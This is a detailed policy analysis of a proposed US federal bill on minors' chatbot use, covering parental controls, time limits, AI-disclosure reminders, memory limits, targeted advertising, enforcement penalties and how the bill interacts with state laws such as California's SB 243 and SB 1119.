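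Because each chatbot would have its own limit, parents would have to use a separate dashboard for each one. JCOTS makes a similar complaint about companies' current voluntary controls, which leave parents to manage different safety features across many products. A limit set on the phone could cover several chatbots at once, but the bill regulates chatbot services, not phones.

### Explaining the settings and reporting problems

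Before a parent creates a family account, the company must explain its policies on each control, what each option does, and how to view and change the settings. A link to a web page is enough. This explanation and the disclosure beside each default would at least force companies to state how they interpret "most protective", so parents and the FTC could compare time limits across services.

The duty to describe each default applies only "within a family account". A teen with an ordinary account might therefore lose access after an hour without any explanation of the rule, and his parent might not find one in the account either.

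Section 5(d) requires companies to give minors and parents an easy way to report "violations of the parental controls or settings". A father could report that ChatGPT kept working after his daughter's time ran out. Companies must also let families contact them about any other matter related to a minor's use, which would cover a complaint about sexual content. But the April text sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't require companies to fix the problem or pass complaints to the FTC. In Virginia, JCOTS suggests annual reports to a state agency on user complaints, which would make it easier to notice a control that failed repeatedly.

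### Evidence on time limits

The closest evidence comes from social media. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports the results of a pilot the department commissioned with teenagers aged 13 to 17. The research firm Savanta conducted 309 interviews with teenagers and their parents. During May 2026, some families then limited each of six social media apps to 15 minutes a day, some blocked the apps from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., others removed them, and a control group changed nothing.

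The 15-minute limit had the lowest compliance. It interrupted conversations and led to the most requests for parents to override it, although participants also described using the apps more deliberately. The curfew was the easiest restriction to enforce and brought the most consistent reports of better sleep. Many families kept it after the study. Some teenagers in all three groups got around the rules, most often by switching to messaging platforms or other devices.

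The pilot is weak evidence of whether the restrictions work, since the families volunteered, reported their own behavior and sometimes followed a different restriction from the one assigned. It is more useful for anticipating practical problems. The bill guarantees parents a limit on total time, which families in the pilot found the hardest kind of restriction to follow, and doesn't clearly guarantee a curfew. A chatbot limit might cause less trouble with friends, because it wouldn't cut a teen out of a group chat, but it would interrupt conversations in the same way. Fifteen minutes is also an unusually short limit, so we can't infer much from the pilot about how families would cope with two hours.

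The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* describes a much larger planned trial, with around 4,000 students aged 12 to 15 at ten schools in Bradford, England. Researchers currently plan to limit them to one hour of social media a day and block it overnight. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, the study's registration, lists anxiety as the main outcome and specifies that researchers will randomize whole year groups. Most classmates would face the same restriction, unlike in the DSIT pilot. Because the trial combines a daily cap with an overnight curfew, it can't show which of them caused any benefit. In July 2026, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the results were not yet available.

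It is also unclear whether less time with a chatbot would help. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared people who chatted with Replika with others who played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants did so daily for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

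Other studies suggest that the purpose of a conversation matters as well as its length. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less interaction with other people. The researchers adjusted for the many users who dropped out, but they didn't assign anyone to use the service, so other differences between users could explain part of the result.

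*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people. Participants who saw the chatbot as a friend ended the study somewhat more dependent on it and socializing slightly less. This is a correlation within the experiment, so it doesn't show that seeing a chatbot as a friend causes dependence. Still, if companionship is the main risk, a single daily limit is poorly targeted, because it would restrict a 16-year-old's chemistry homework as much as an equally long conversation with a chatbot playing a girlfriend.

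### Evidence on reminders that a chatbot is AI

The evidence on transparency labels is better than the evidence on time limits, but most of it is discouraging. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. They randomly assigned participants to see no label, a prominent AI label, or that label plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions.

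The AI label made practically no difference. Participants moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it. The label didn't make the chatbot seem noticeably less warm or more manipulative either. When participants also learned what the chatbot was trying to do, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, 98% to 99% recognized this. The experiment tested adults in one short political conversation, so it doesn't show how repeated labels would affect a lonely teenager. But it raises doubts about a label that discloses only that the chatbot is AI, which is all the April text requires.

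Teenagers can also become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teens' use of AI companions and found that knowing the companion was AI didn't prevent users from feeling guilt, obligation or grief. People who post about their attachments on Reddit are not typical users, but they include the kind of user the label should help most.

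Reminders might even hurt some users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that an isolated person may feel even more alone after a reminder that their only source of support isn't human, and that in extreme cases the distress could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They don't reject all reminders, but want research on when companies should send or pause them. The paper doesn't test whether reminders cause the harm it predicts. If they are right, a fixed interval is a poor design, because the reminder could appear at the worst point in a conversation.

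They also argue that people confide in chatbots because they know a machine won't judge them. The evidence on this is mixed. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants revealed more about themselves when they believed the chatbot was a person. A label saying the chatbot is a machine could therefore protect someone who mistakes it for a person. A six-year-old is more likely to make that mistake than a sixteen-year-old, but the studies of adults and teens offer little guidance on children that young.

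The April text lets parents set the interval, but the company must still choose the most protective default. California's SB 243 requires break reminders for minors every three hours, and two Virginia bills would have required notices every 30 minutes, according to JCOTS. A cautious company might show one after every few messages. Yet *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for users of ChatGPT and Claude, notes that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of them. It recommends limiting redundant warnings and letting users control their frequency. The shortest interval might therefore protect a teen less than a longer one, and a company could reasonably cite this research to defend a longer default.

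### The objection to a design mandate

Reason Foundation objects that the bill regulates how companies design chatbots instead of whether the results are safe. It argues that the required controls would "freeze product design at enactment" and rest on the assumption that one design suits every service. It would rather Congress encourage parental controls than punish companies that depart from a rigid standard.

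"Freeze" overstates what the bill would do to most of the controls on the list. A company could add a curfew, a content filter or a separate homework limit, and it would have a lot of freedom in how to build the required switches. The objection is much stronger for the fixed teen settings. If a company found that frequent labels upset lonely teenagers without informing them, it would still have to show the labels to every known teen without a family account, though it could argue about which interval is most protective.

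Reason Foundation's alternative doesn't specify what incentives would persuade companies to offer good controls, or parents to use them. Strict defaults protect children whose parents never open the settings, which voluntary tools often fail to do.

ITIF calls the bill flawed but praises it for letting parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and disable rewards and push notifications. It argues that parents should decide because a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. It opposes government-set time caps and would let chatbot companies choose whether to remind users to take breaks, as streaming services do. It also expects users to dismiss mandatory labels without reading them, as they do with cookie banners.

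The family account mostly meets ITIF's standard because a parent can change whatever the company sets. The ordinary teen account does not, because federal law would require a time limit, the company would choose it, and the teen's parent would have a say only by accepting the chat log too. ITIF also suggests letting parents restrict sycophantic language, which might address emotional dependence more directly than badges or labels do. The April text does not include this control.

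## What limits would apply to chatbot memory and advertising?

Section 5(a)(2) of the U.S. Senate's April text would let a parent with a family account limit how many of a minor's earlier messages a chatbot can use in its answers. The parent would set the limit as either a number of inputs or a period of time. Once the minor's messages and personal data passed that limit, the company would have to delete them from "any memory" that the chatbot uses to generate outputs.

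Section 6 bans targeted advertising based on minors' data. The ban covers every known minor with an account, whether or not a parent has opened a family account, and parents can't waive it.

### Context, saved memory and the chat log

A language model doesn't store anything between messages. Each time a user sends one, the service gives the model the conversation so far, called the context, and the model writes its reply from that text. Many services also keep notes, such as "plays the cello", in a saved memory and add them to the context of later conversations. The chat log is the record a parent can read.

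The limit covers the context and the saved memory but not the chat log, because the parent has a separate right to the full record. The company would keep the old messages but stop giving them to the model, so the limit does little to protect them from hackers or from a parent. It goes further than OpenAI's existing control, since switching off saved memories in ChatGPT affects what the service carries into later conversations but doesn't limit the length of the current one.

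Suppose a father sets the limit at 20 inputs, and his 15-year-old daughter sends 60 messages in one evening. In message 4, she says she has been skipping meals and felt faint at practice. In message 10, she pastes the instructions for a history essay. In message 60, she asks for a training plan for a 10-kilometer race.

The clause most naturally means a moving window of the latest 20 messages. The essay instructions would drop out at message 30, so she would have to paste them in again if she were still writing. By message 60, the first 40 messages would be gone, and the chatbot would write the training plan without the information that she had been skipping meals.

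| | What it contains | What is left at message 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Context** | The current conversation, as the model receives it | Her messages 41 to 60 |
| **Saved memory** | Notes for later conversations | Nothing drawn from messages 1 to 40 |
| **Chat log** | The record for the parent | All 60 messages and all the replies |

The clause could also mean that the company wipes everything after each block of 20 messages. At message 60, the chatbot would have the same messages under either reading. At message 41, it would have only that one message, whereas a moving window would still contain messages 22 to 41. Companies would probably choose the moving window because a sudden wipe would disrupt more homework.

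The wording creates other problems. An "input" could be the word "ok" or a 300-page textbook, so 20 inputs could be very little text or an enormous amount. Some chatbots can search a user's past conversations, which makes the log a form of memory, so the company would have to block searches of anything past the limit. And if the same chatbot wrote the father's weekly summary, the limit, read literally, would stop it from using most of the week's messages. The company could avoid this by using a separate system for the summaries.

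The clause also covers only the minor's inputs and personal data, not the chatbot's replies. If a chatbot had played a girl's devoted boyfriend for 40 messages, the company could arguably delete her messages but keep the chatbot's, and the role-play would continue. Any reply that repeated her secrets would probably contain her personal data, so the company would have to delete it too. Most companies would presumably delete both sides, since half a conversation gives a model little useful context.

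### The preset tiers

Section 5(b)(2) requires companies to offer "several pre-set tiered options" that balance protection against the chatbot's effectiveness, because few parents know whether 20 inputs is a lot. A company might offer presets of 20, 100 and 500 inputs, with a short explanation of each. The default would be the most protective preset, in this case 20.

The memory default is clearer than the default time limit because the bill ties it to the company's own presets, but a company could weaken either one by offering only loose options. If the tiers were 500, 1,000 and 5,000 inputs, the default of 500 would leave nearly every conversation intact. The FTC could object that such tiers don't balance anything. Balance also doesn't seem to require a tier of zero, since a chatbot that couldn't use the previous message would be nearly useless.

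The bill is less clear on whether a parent could also enter their own number. Section 5(a)(2) lets the parent "set the number", which suggests they can choose any number, and the tiers look like an easier alternative to entering one. But a company could argue that a parent sets the number by picking a tier.

A teen with an ordinary account would have no memory tiers and no limit on memory, since it isn't among the six fixed controls. The omission is odd because the teenagers in the best-known lawsuits were all old enough for such an account. The sponsors may have worried that fixing memory at its strictest setting would ruin the chatbot for schoolwork, but they could have fixed it at a middle tier.

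### Evidence that long conversations weaken safeguards

The sponsors justify the limit by citing "chatbot drift" in long conversations, but their one-page summary on the U.S. Senate's website gives no figures for it. They also promise that time and memory limits would work "without impacting chatbot functionality". That is hard to believe when a memory limit makes a chatbot lose the essay instructions, and the April text itself allows for a trade-off.

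OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. Its example was a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It is unclear how much safeguards still weaken during long conversations in the chatbots minors use now, because the estimate doesn't compare long conversations with short ones and newer models have since replaced those OpenAI tested.

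Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine investigated chatbots as a source of emotional support for teens in November 2025 and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". According to Straight Arrow News, the chatbots handled direct statements like "I want to die" but consistently failed when distress was subtler or unfolded over time. This offers only limited support for a memory limit, because subtle distress is hard to recognize even in a short conversation and the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

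A short memory may even make a chatbot less safe. As the girl with the training plan shows, a chatbot can't recognize distress that builds up over 60 messages if it can use only the last 20. The company could run a separate safety check on the full log, since the clause restricts only the memory used to generate outputs. But if that check made the chatbot display a hotline number, someone could argue that the company had used old messages to generate an output. A court would probably reject that argument, but a short exemption for safety checks would remove the doubt.

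The limit would probably reduce drift if drift comes from the build-up of earlier messages, because the chatbot would in effect keep starting over. That depends on the parent limiting inputs rather than time. With a one-day limit, all 300 messages of a conversation that lasted through the night would stay in the context, and this kind of conversation worries the sponsors most. The clause lists inputs and time as alternatives, so a company might offer only a time limit.

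Nobody has published a message count at which a chatbot becomes unsafe, and the count surely differs between models. Under the April text, the Government Accountability Office would look for one, but its report would come too late to help companies choose their first tiers.

### The dispute over a 30-day limit

At the Senate Commerce Committee's August 5 meeting, members argued about memory in a different bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, which Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in March. His original version would have required the FTC to set how long a chatbot could use a minor's data to shape its replies. He later replaced that requirement with limits written into the bill.

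Under the U.S. Senate's text of Markey's substitute, a chatbot could use a known minor's personal data only if it had collected the data in the current "session". A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message, or three days after it began if that came sooner. A notification from the chatbot couldn't restart the 12-hour period. A teen who chatted only in the evenings would start a new session every day.

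A parent could lengthen either period, but the total could not exceed 30 days. The company would first have to get verifiable parental consent for that specific choice and warn the parent that safeguards may become less effective in long or highly personalized interactions. It could not preselect the longer period or make it a condition of using the chatbot.

Cruz moved to remove the 30-day maximum. According to LaCasse in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, he called it a "one-size fits all limit" and said that a default made sense but that parents must be able to choose another period or opt out of automatic deletion. He gave the example of language learning, where a longer memory could make a chatbot more useful (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

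Markey was willing to let parents extend the memory to 30 days but no further. According to LaCasse, he argued that long exchanges that become very personal can make a child more attached to a chatbot and its safeguards less effective. Casper quotes him calling the limit a guardrail against "effectively having a permanent memory for minors". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also said that unlimited memory posed risks to children.

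Cruz's example is fair. A chatbot that helps a 12-year-old with Spanish is more useful in March if it can still use the list of verbs she got wrong in January. The cap would also affect only parents who had completed a separate consent process and read a warning, so they are unlikely to have chosen a longer memory by accident. But a parent who extended the memory for Spanish would extend it for everything else the girl typed, including what she said about her friends and her weight. Neither bill separates learning progress from personal conversations. A rule that let a chatbot keep the first for a year and the second for three days would address much of both senators' concern, although companies would find it harder to apply.

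The Senate Commerce Committee adopted Cruz's amendment 15 to 13, along party lines, according to LaCasse. K-12 Dive also reports that the amendment would let parents opt out of the 30-day cap. Casper writes that the committee preserved the cap, but this appears to be a mistake, because the committee's own list of changes to the bill includes "Cruz 1, as modified".

The list doesn't show how the committee modified the amendment, so it is less certain whether the three-day default remains. LaCasse says the amendment also eliminated automatic deletion by default, but Cruz's remarks suggest he wanted to keep a default and let parents change it. The privacy group EPIC, which had endorsed the bill, welcomed the vote but said the committee had weakened or removed some provisions (EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026)).

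Cruz's position matches the April text of his bill, which sets no maximum, so a parent could choose a memory of several years. The bills differ more in whom they cover. Markey's default session would apply to every known minor, including teens whose parents had turned down a family account. If Congress passed both bills and the default survived, it would fill the gap the CHATBOT Act leaves for those teens. But it would do little about drift within a single night, since even 300 messages sent before morning would belong to one session.

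### The ban on targeted advertising

Section 6 of the U.S. Senate's April text would bar a covered entity from using a known minor's personal data for targeted advertising. Its definition of targeted advertising includes any "effort to market a product or service" to the minor based on data collected from them, so it should cover a sponsored recommendation inside a chatbot's reply as well as a banner beside it. The ban doesn't depend on where the ad appears, so Meta probably couldn't use a teen's conversations in its standalone AI app to choose which ads the teen sees on Instagram.

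As eWeek noted, this is not a blanket ban on ads. A company could still show a minor:

- an ad that responds to her most recent prompt;
- a contextual ad, which depends on the content of the service where it appears and doesn't vary with her personal data;
- an age-appropriate ad meant for children or teens, if her age is the only personal information the company uses to choose it.

It could also use personal data to measure how many people an ad reached and how well it performed.

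Suppose a 15-year-old types, "My acne is back and the homecoming dance is Saturday. What works fast?" The table shows how the rule would apply to some ads that might follow.

| Ad | Legal under the April text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Acne cream, beside the reply** | Yes | Responds to her most recent prompt |
| **Acne cream, two days later during algebra homework** | No | Uses an earlier message |
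| **Calculator, shown to everyone on a homework page** | Yes | Contextual |
| **School notebooks, shown to all 15-year-olds** | Yes | Uses only her age |
| **Local gym, chosen by her age and town** | No | Uses her town as well as her age |
| **Acne cream, shown to her father because of her chats** | Apparently yes | Definition covers only marketing to the minor |

The exception for the latest prompt is the most important one. It allows ads like those in a search engine, where someone who types "acne cream" sees ads for acne cream. But people tell chatbots more than they type into a search box, and the girl's message shows that she is anxious and in a hurry. An advertiser could respond with an ad for an expensive treatment that promises clear skin by Saturday. The April text requires ads chosen by age to be age-appropriate, but that requirement doesn't cover ads based on a prompt.

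A company could also get a minor to trigger the exception. During the algebra homework, the chatbot could ask whether her skin was any better. If she answered "not really", that would be her most recent prompt, and the ad for acne cream would be legal again. A parent could partly prevent this by shortening the chatbot's memory so it no longer included the earlier message, but a teen with an ordinary account would have no such limit.

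The bill is also unclear about ads that respond to the latest prompt but are chosen partly using older data. For example, the company might show the girl the most expensive cream because she mentioned last month that her family was rich. The contextual exception rules out ads that vary with personal data, but the exception for the latest prompt has no such wording, and the company could argue that the difference is deliberate. The FTC would have a good argument that an ad chosen partly because of last month's message is not just a response to today's.

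The last row of the table looks like a drafting mistake. The bill defines targeted advertising as marketing "to a child or teen user", so an ad aimed at the girl's father falls outside it, even if the company chose the ad by reading her conversations. He might learn about her acne from an ad even if he had respected her privacy by turning down a family account, which would have let him read her chat log. The senators could fix this by banning the use of a minor's data to target ads at anyone.

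The Youth AI Privacy Act is much stricter. Markey's substitute would prohibit advertising to known minors, including ads shown beside a chatbot's reply. It would also stop a chatbot from recommending a product to a minor if a financial connection with the seller materially affected the recommendation. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate's text of that bill, the reason is that companies can put ads inside a chatbot's answers, where young users find them hard to recognize. The April text of the CHATBOT Act doesn't require companies to label such recommendations as ads, although the FTC could still treat a hidden ad as deceptive under its general powers.

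Markey's substitute would also generally bar companies from training models on minors' data, except to find and fix risks of harm. The CHATBOT Act's April text has no such ban, so a company could delete the 15-year-old's message from the chatbot's memory, keep it out of its ad system, and still use it to train the next model.

The advertising ban might change little for ChatGPT at first, because OpenAI already shows no ads in the teen version. It would matter more if OpenAI changed that policy, or for smaller companion apps that need the ad revenue.

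## Who would enforce the bill, and what would happen to state laws?

The FTC would enforce every requirement in the April text, and state attorneys general could sue over some of them. Families would get no new right to sue. Most state chatbot laws would stay in force, because section 9 overrides them only where they conflict with the federal rules.

### Enforcement by the FTC

Section 8 of the U.S. Senate's April text treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can already sue a chatbot company that treats children unfairly, but it generally can't get a civil penalty for a first offense unless the company broke a rule. The main effect of Section 8 would be to allow penalties for first offenses, such as giving an ordinary account to a child the company knows is 11.

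The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. The same maximum applies to other laws that borrow the FTC Act's penalties, as this bill would. The FTC last raised it, from $51,744, in January 2025. The FTC normally adjusts it for inflation every year, but the code still showed the 2025 figure in July 2026. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) also left that agency's penalties unchanged for the year, citing White House budget guidance. The same guidance probably explains why the FTC's figure hasn't changed.

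The April text doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts. For example, if a company knows that 10,000 of its users are under 13 and lets them keep chatting on ordinary accounts for 30 days, the text doesn't specify how many violations that is.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
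| **Each day the company has the policy** | 30 | About $1.6 million |
| **Each child** | 10,000 | About $531 million |
| **Each child on each day** | 300,000 | About $15.9 billion |

Counting one violation per child seems the most natural method, because section 3 requires a family account for every "individual" the company knows is a child. The government could ask for the largest figure, since the FTC Act treats each day of a continuing failure to follow a rule as a separate violation. A court might count differently if the company only left an explanation off a web page, because that is a single mistake regardless of how many parents visit the page.

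Courts rarely impose penalties close to the maximum. The FTC Act directs them to consider how culpable the company was, whether it had broken the rules before, and whether it could pay and stay in business. The $53,088 figure is only what the FTC can seek in litigation, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). Many cases settle before a court sets a penalty, because the government then doesn't have to prove what a company knew about thousands of separate users and the company avoids the risk of a ruinous judgment.

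TikTok's recent COPPA settlement shows how far below the maximum a penalty can fall. In August 2026, TikTok and its parent company ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million to end a 2024 lawsuit by the Justice Department, which usually handles penalty cases that the FTC refers to it. The suit accused them of knowingly allowing "millions of children under 13" on the platform, according to Biometric Update's *US sues TikTok for alleged violations of kids privacy court order*. If the government had counted just one violation for each of one million children, the maximum at today's rate would have been about $53 billion. The settlement was less than 1% of that, or $400 per child.

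TikTok would have paid $300 million immediately and the other $100 million only if a court ended a 2019 order against Musical.ly, the app that became part of TikTok. *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Judge George Wu doubted whether there were good enough reasons to end the order. Wu rejected the settlement on September 21, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). The $400 million still indicates what the government was willing to accept.

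Musical.ly had paid only $5.7 million in 2019, but the accompanying order requires reports and record-keeping until 2029, and the government later accused TikTok of violating it. Such an order could matter more to a chatbot company than the first payment, because violating it would bring further penalties.

Reason Foundation's warning about penalties of more than $50,000 per violation is therefore accurate as a maximum but a poor guide to what a company would pay. But even a few hundred dollars per child could ruin a small companion app.

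Section 8 gives the FTC only its usual jurisdiction, which generally excludes nonprofits. The agency might therefore be unable to enforce the bill against a charity that ran a counseling chatbot for teenagers. A state could still sue the charity, because the bill lets states sue any "covered entity".

### Lawsuits by state attorneys general

A state attorney general could sue in federal court if a company's violation of section 3 or 4 had harmed or threatened the state's residents. Those sections contain the family-account rule for children, the consent rule for teens and the duty to close older accounts. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that attorneys general from 42 states signed a letter to AI developers about sycophantic and delusional outputs. The April text of the CHATBOT Act has no rule against sycophancy,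 so it would not let them sue over it.

A state could ask the court to stop the violation, enforce compliance with the Act and award damages or restitution to residents. The April text doesn't list civil penalties among the states' remedies, so Ohio probably couldn't demand $53,088 per child. It would have to show how an unapproved account had harmed a 15-year-old. That harm might be very small unless the teenager had paid for a subscription or been injured, so an order to fix the sign-up process would often be more valuable than damages.

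A state attorney general must send the FTC written notice and a copy of the complaint before suing, or immediately after filing if advance notice isn't feasible. The FTC can then join the case, argue any issue and appeal, but it can't veto the suit.

If the FTC sues first, no state may sue the same company over the same violation until the federal case ends. That could take years. The government sued TikTok in 2024, for example, and did not reach a deal until August 2026. But the restriction is fairly narrow. It only bars new cases, so a state that had already sued could apparently continue. A state could also sue over a different violation. If the FTC's case concerned 11-year-olds without family accounts, a state could still sue over teens whose parents had never consented. States could also keep investigating under their own laws.

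### Could a state sue over faulty parental controls?

The bill doesn't let states enforce section 5, which contains the parental controls. Suppose a mother in Ohio limits her 11-year-old son to 45 minutes a day, but a fault in the software lets him chat for three hours. The FTC could sue over a violation of section 5, but Ohio would have to find a violation of section 3 or 4 to sue under the bill.

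It has a good argument under section 3, which says the company must require a child to "create and maintain" a family account that meets section 5's requirements. An account with a broken time limit doesn't meet them. The company could reply that if every breach of section 5 also broke section 3, the senators would have had no reason to leave section 5 off the list.

A court could partly accept both arguments by separating the account's features from the company's other duties. Time limits, chat logs and strict defaults are features of the account, so Ohio could sue if they were missing or didn't work. The explanation a company owes parents before they open an account and the channel for complaints are less clearly part of the account, so the court might leave those duties to the FTC.

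Ohio would have a weaker case if the boy were 15. Section 4 requires the company to offer his mother a family account that meets section 5, but doesn't repeat the word "maintain". If the time limit worked when she accepted the offer and failed six months later, the company could argue that it had complied. The state would have a stronger case if she had turned the family account down, because section 4 requires the company to fix the six basic controls at their defaults on an ordinary teen account. The company might also try to rely on the clause that protects reasonable efforts to obtain parental consent. Adding section 5 to the list of sections that states can enforce would settle these questions.

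The advertising ban in section 6 is also missing from the list, and nothing in section 3 or 4 refers to it. If a company used a girl's old messages about her acne to choose ads for her, only the FTC could enforce the ban. Ohio could still check whether its own consumer-protection law applied.

### Lawsuits by families

The April text has no clause that lets a parent or a minor sue. If a father revoked his consent and the company left his daughter's account open, he could complain to the FTC or his state's attorney general, but neither would have to act.

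Bereaved parents who have sued chatbot companies rely mainly on state law, such as the rules on negligence and defective products, and the bill doesn't abolish those claims. It might help some families, because courts in many states accept a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. A company that had followed the bill would cite its compliance as evidence of care, though that wouldn't normally decide the case.

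California already gives families more than the federal bill would. Under its SB 243, a person injured by a violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. Families can therefore recover money without calculating the dollar value of the harm.

### Which state laws would survive?

State legislatures have moved much faster than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Twelve states enacted rules for companion chatbots in 2026 (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The laws are fairly similar. They combine a short set of duties toward all users with extra protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, 2026).

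Section 9 would displace a state law "only to the extent" that it conflicts with the federal Act. Courts usually find a conflict when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. If the state rule is stricter, a company can usually obey both by following the state rule. Under Section 9, nothing in the Act prohibits a state from enacting a law that gives "greater protection to children".

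It isn't clear whether the clause protecting stricter state laws for "children" covers teenagers. The bill defines a child as someone under 13 and elsewhere uses "children and teens" to refer to both groups. The senators may have used "children" in its everyday sense, but a court would normally apply the bill's definition, and the clause would then protect stricter state laws only for children under 13.

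To defeat a state law for teens that this clause doesn't protect, a company would still have to show that the law conflicts with the bill, most likely by arguing that it obstructs Congress's plan. If a state banned companion chatbots for everyone under 18, a company could argue that Congress wanted parents of teens to make that decision. The state could answer that the bill lets parents refuse permission but doesn't entitle any teen to a chatbot, and that companies are already free to turn minors away. The state probably has the better argument, but adding "and teens" to the clause would make the argument unnecessary.

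"Greater protection" is harder to define when a state wants to protect a minor from a parent. Suppose a state barred companies from showing parents any conversation in which a minor accused them of abuse. A company with a family account couldn't obey that law and also give the parent the full record. For a 12-year-old, the state could argue that its law gave her greater protection, and the company could argue that the law removed the parental oversight Congress had chosen as the protection. For a 15-year-old, the state would probably lose, because it might not even be able to use the clause. States could perhaps fill this gap, one of the most serious in the April text, for young children, but probably not for teenagers, who are more likely to confide in a chatbot.

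### California's SB 243

SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The table compares the April text with SB 243's main duties as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes them.

| SB 243 | April text | Likely result |
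|---|---|---|
| **Protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to crisis services** | No such duty | State rule survives |
| **Reminder to known minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is AI** | Parent sets the interval for the AI notice | State rule probably survives |
| **Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct** | No such duty | State rule survives |
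| **Yearly reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027** | No such duty | State rule survives |
| **Right of injured people to sue** | No such right | State rule survives |

Only the reminders overlap with a federal control. Suppose a father in California has a family account for his 15-year-old and sets the AI notice to appear every five hours. State law would still require the company to remind the teen every three hours. The company could argue that California had overridden the father's choice, but it can easily comply with both laws, because the federal bill requires it to let him schedule one notice and doesn't prohibit it from showing others.

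State law may also matter for products the federal bill doesn't cover. If the assistant inside Instagram isn't a covered entity, the April text imposes no duties on it, so a state law would have little to conflict with. California could still apply SB 243 if the assistant met the state's definition.

### Stricter laws in Connecticut and California

Connecticut's law took effect on October 1, 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to respond with appropriate resources. According to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), the law also requires hourly reminders to minors that the chatbot isn't human, while California requires them every three hours. Georgia and Washington have also enacted hourly reminders.

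These rules would very likely survive for the same reason as California's. If a mother in Hartford set the federal notice to appear every two hours, the company could comply with both laws by showing one every hour. Hourly notices may not help her child, though, because such labels had little effect in experiments.

It is much harder to say what would happen to a newer California law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. The details below come from the June 25 version of SB 1119, which set a July 1, 2027 deadline for the main duties. Later amendments may have changed them.

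The June version limited a child by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and only a parent could change these limits. Suppose the mother of a 16-year-old in Sacramento consents to an ordinary account and then wants to give him a third hour for an essay. California would let her, but the federal bill would require the company to keep the limit at its most protective setting until she opened a family account. The company couldn't follow both rules, and the federal one would prevail because letting her relax the limit doesn't give her son greater protection.

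California's numbers could still influence the federal rule. The April text sets no number, so a company that had to build a two-hour default for California might use it nationwide. The FTC would not have to accept that default, but it would have a harder time calling two hours careless if the country's most populous state had chosen the same number.

The most serious conflict is over chat logs. The June version of SB 1119 would have required companies to permanently delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let them be kept longer. The CHATBOT Act would give a parent with a family account the right to a "full record", which two days of messages would not provide. A company might comply with both by sending the parent a copy before deleting its own, but the parent would then lose the company's tools for searching and analyzing the old messages.

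If a court decided that the two rules couldn't coexist, which one applied might depend on the minor's age. California could argue that deleting an 11-year-old's log gives her greater privacy protection, so section 9 protects its rule. Section 9 might not protect that rule for a 15-year-old, in which case the company would have to keep the log. Older teenagers would then have less privacy from their parents than young children, which surely no one intended.

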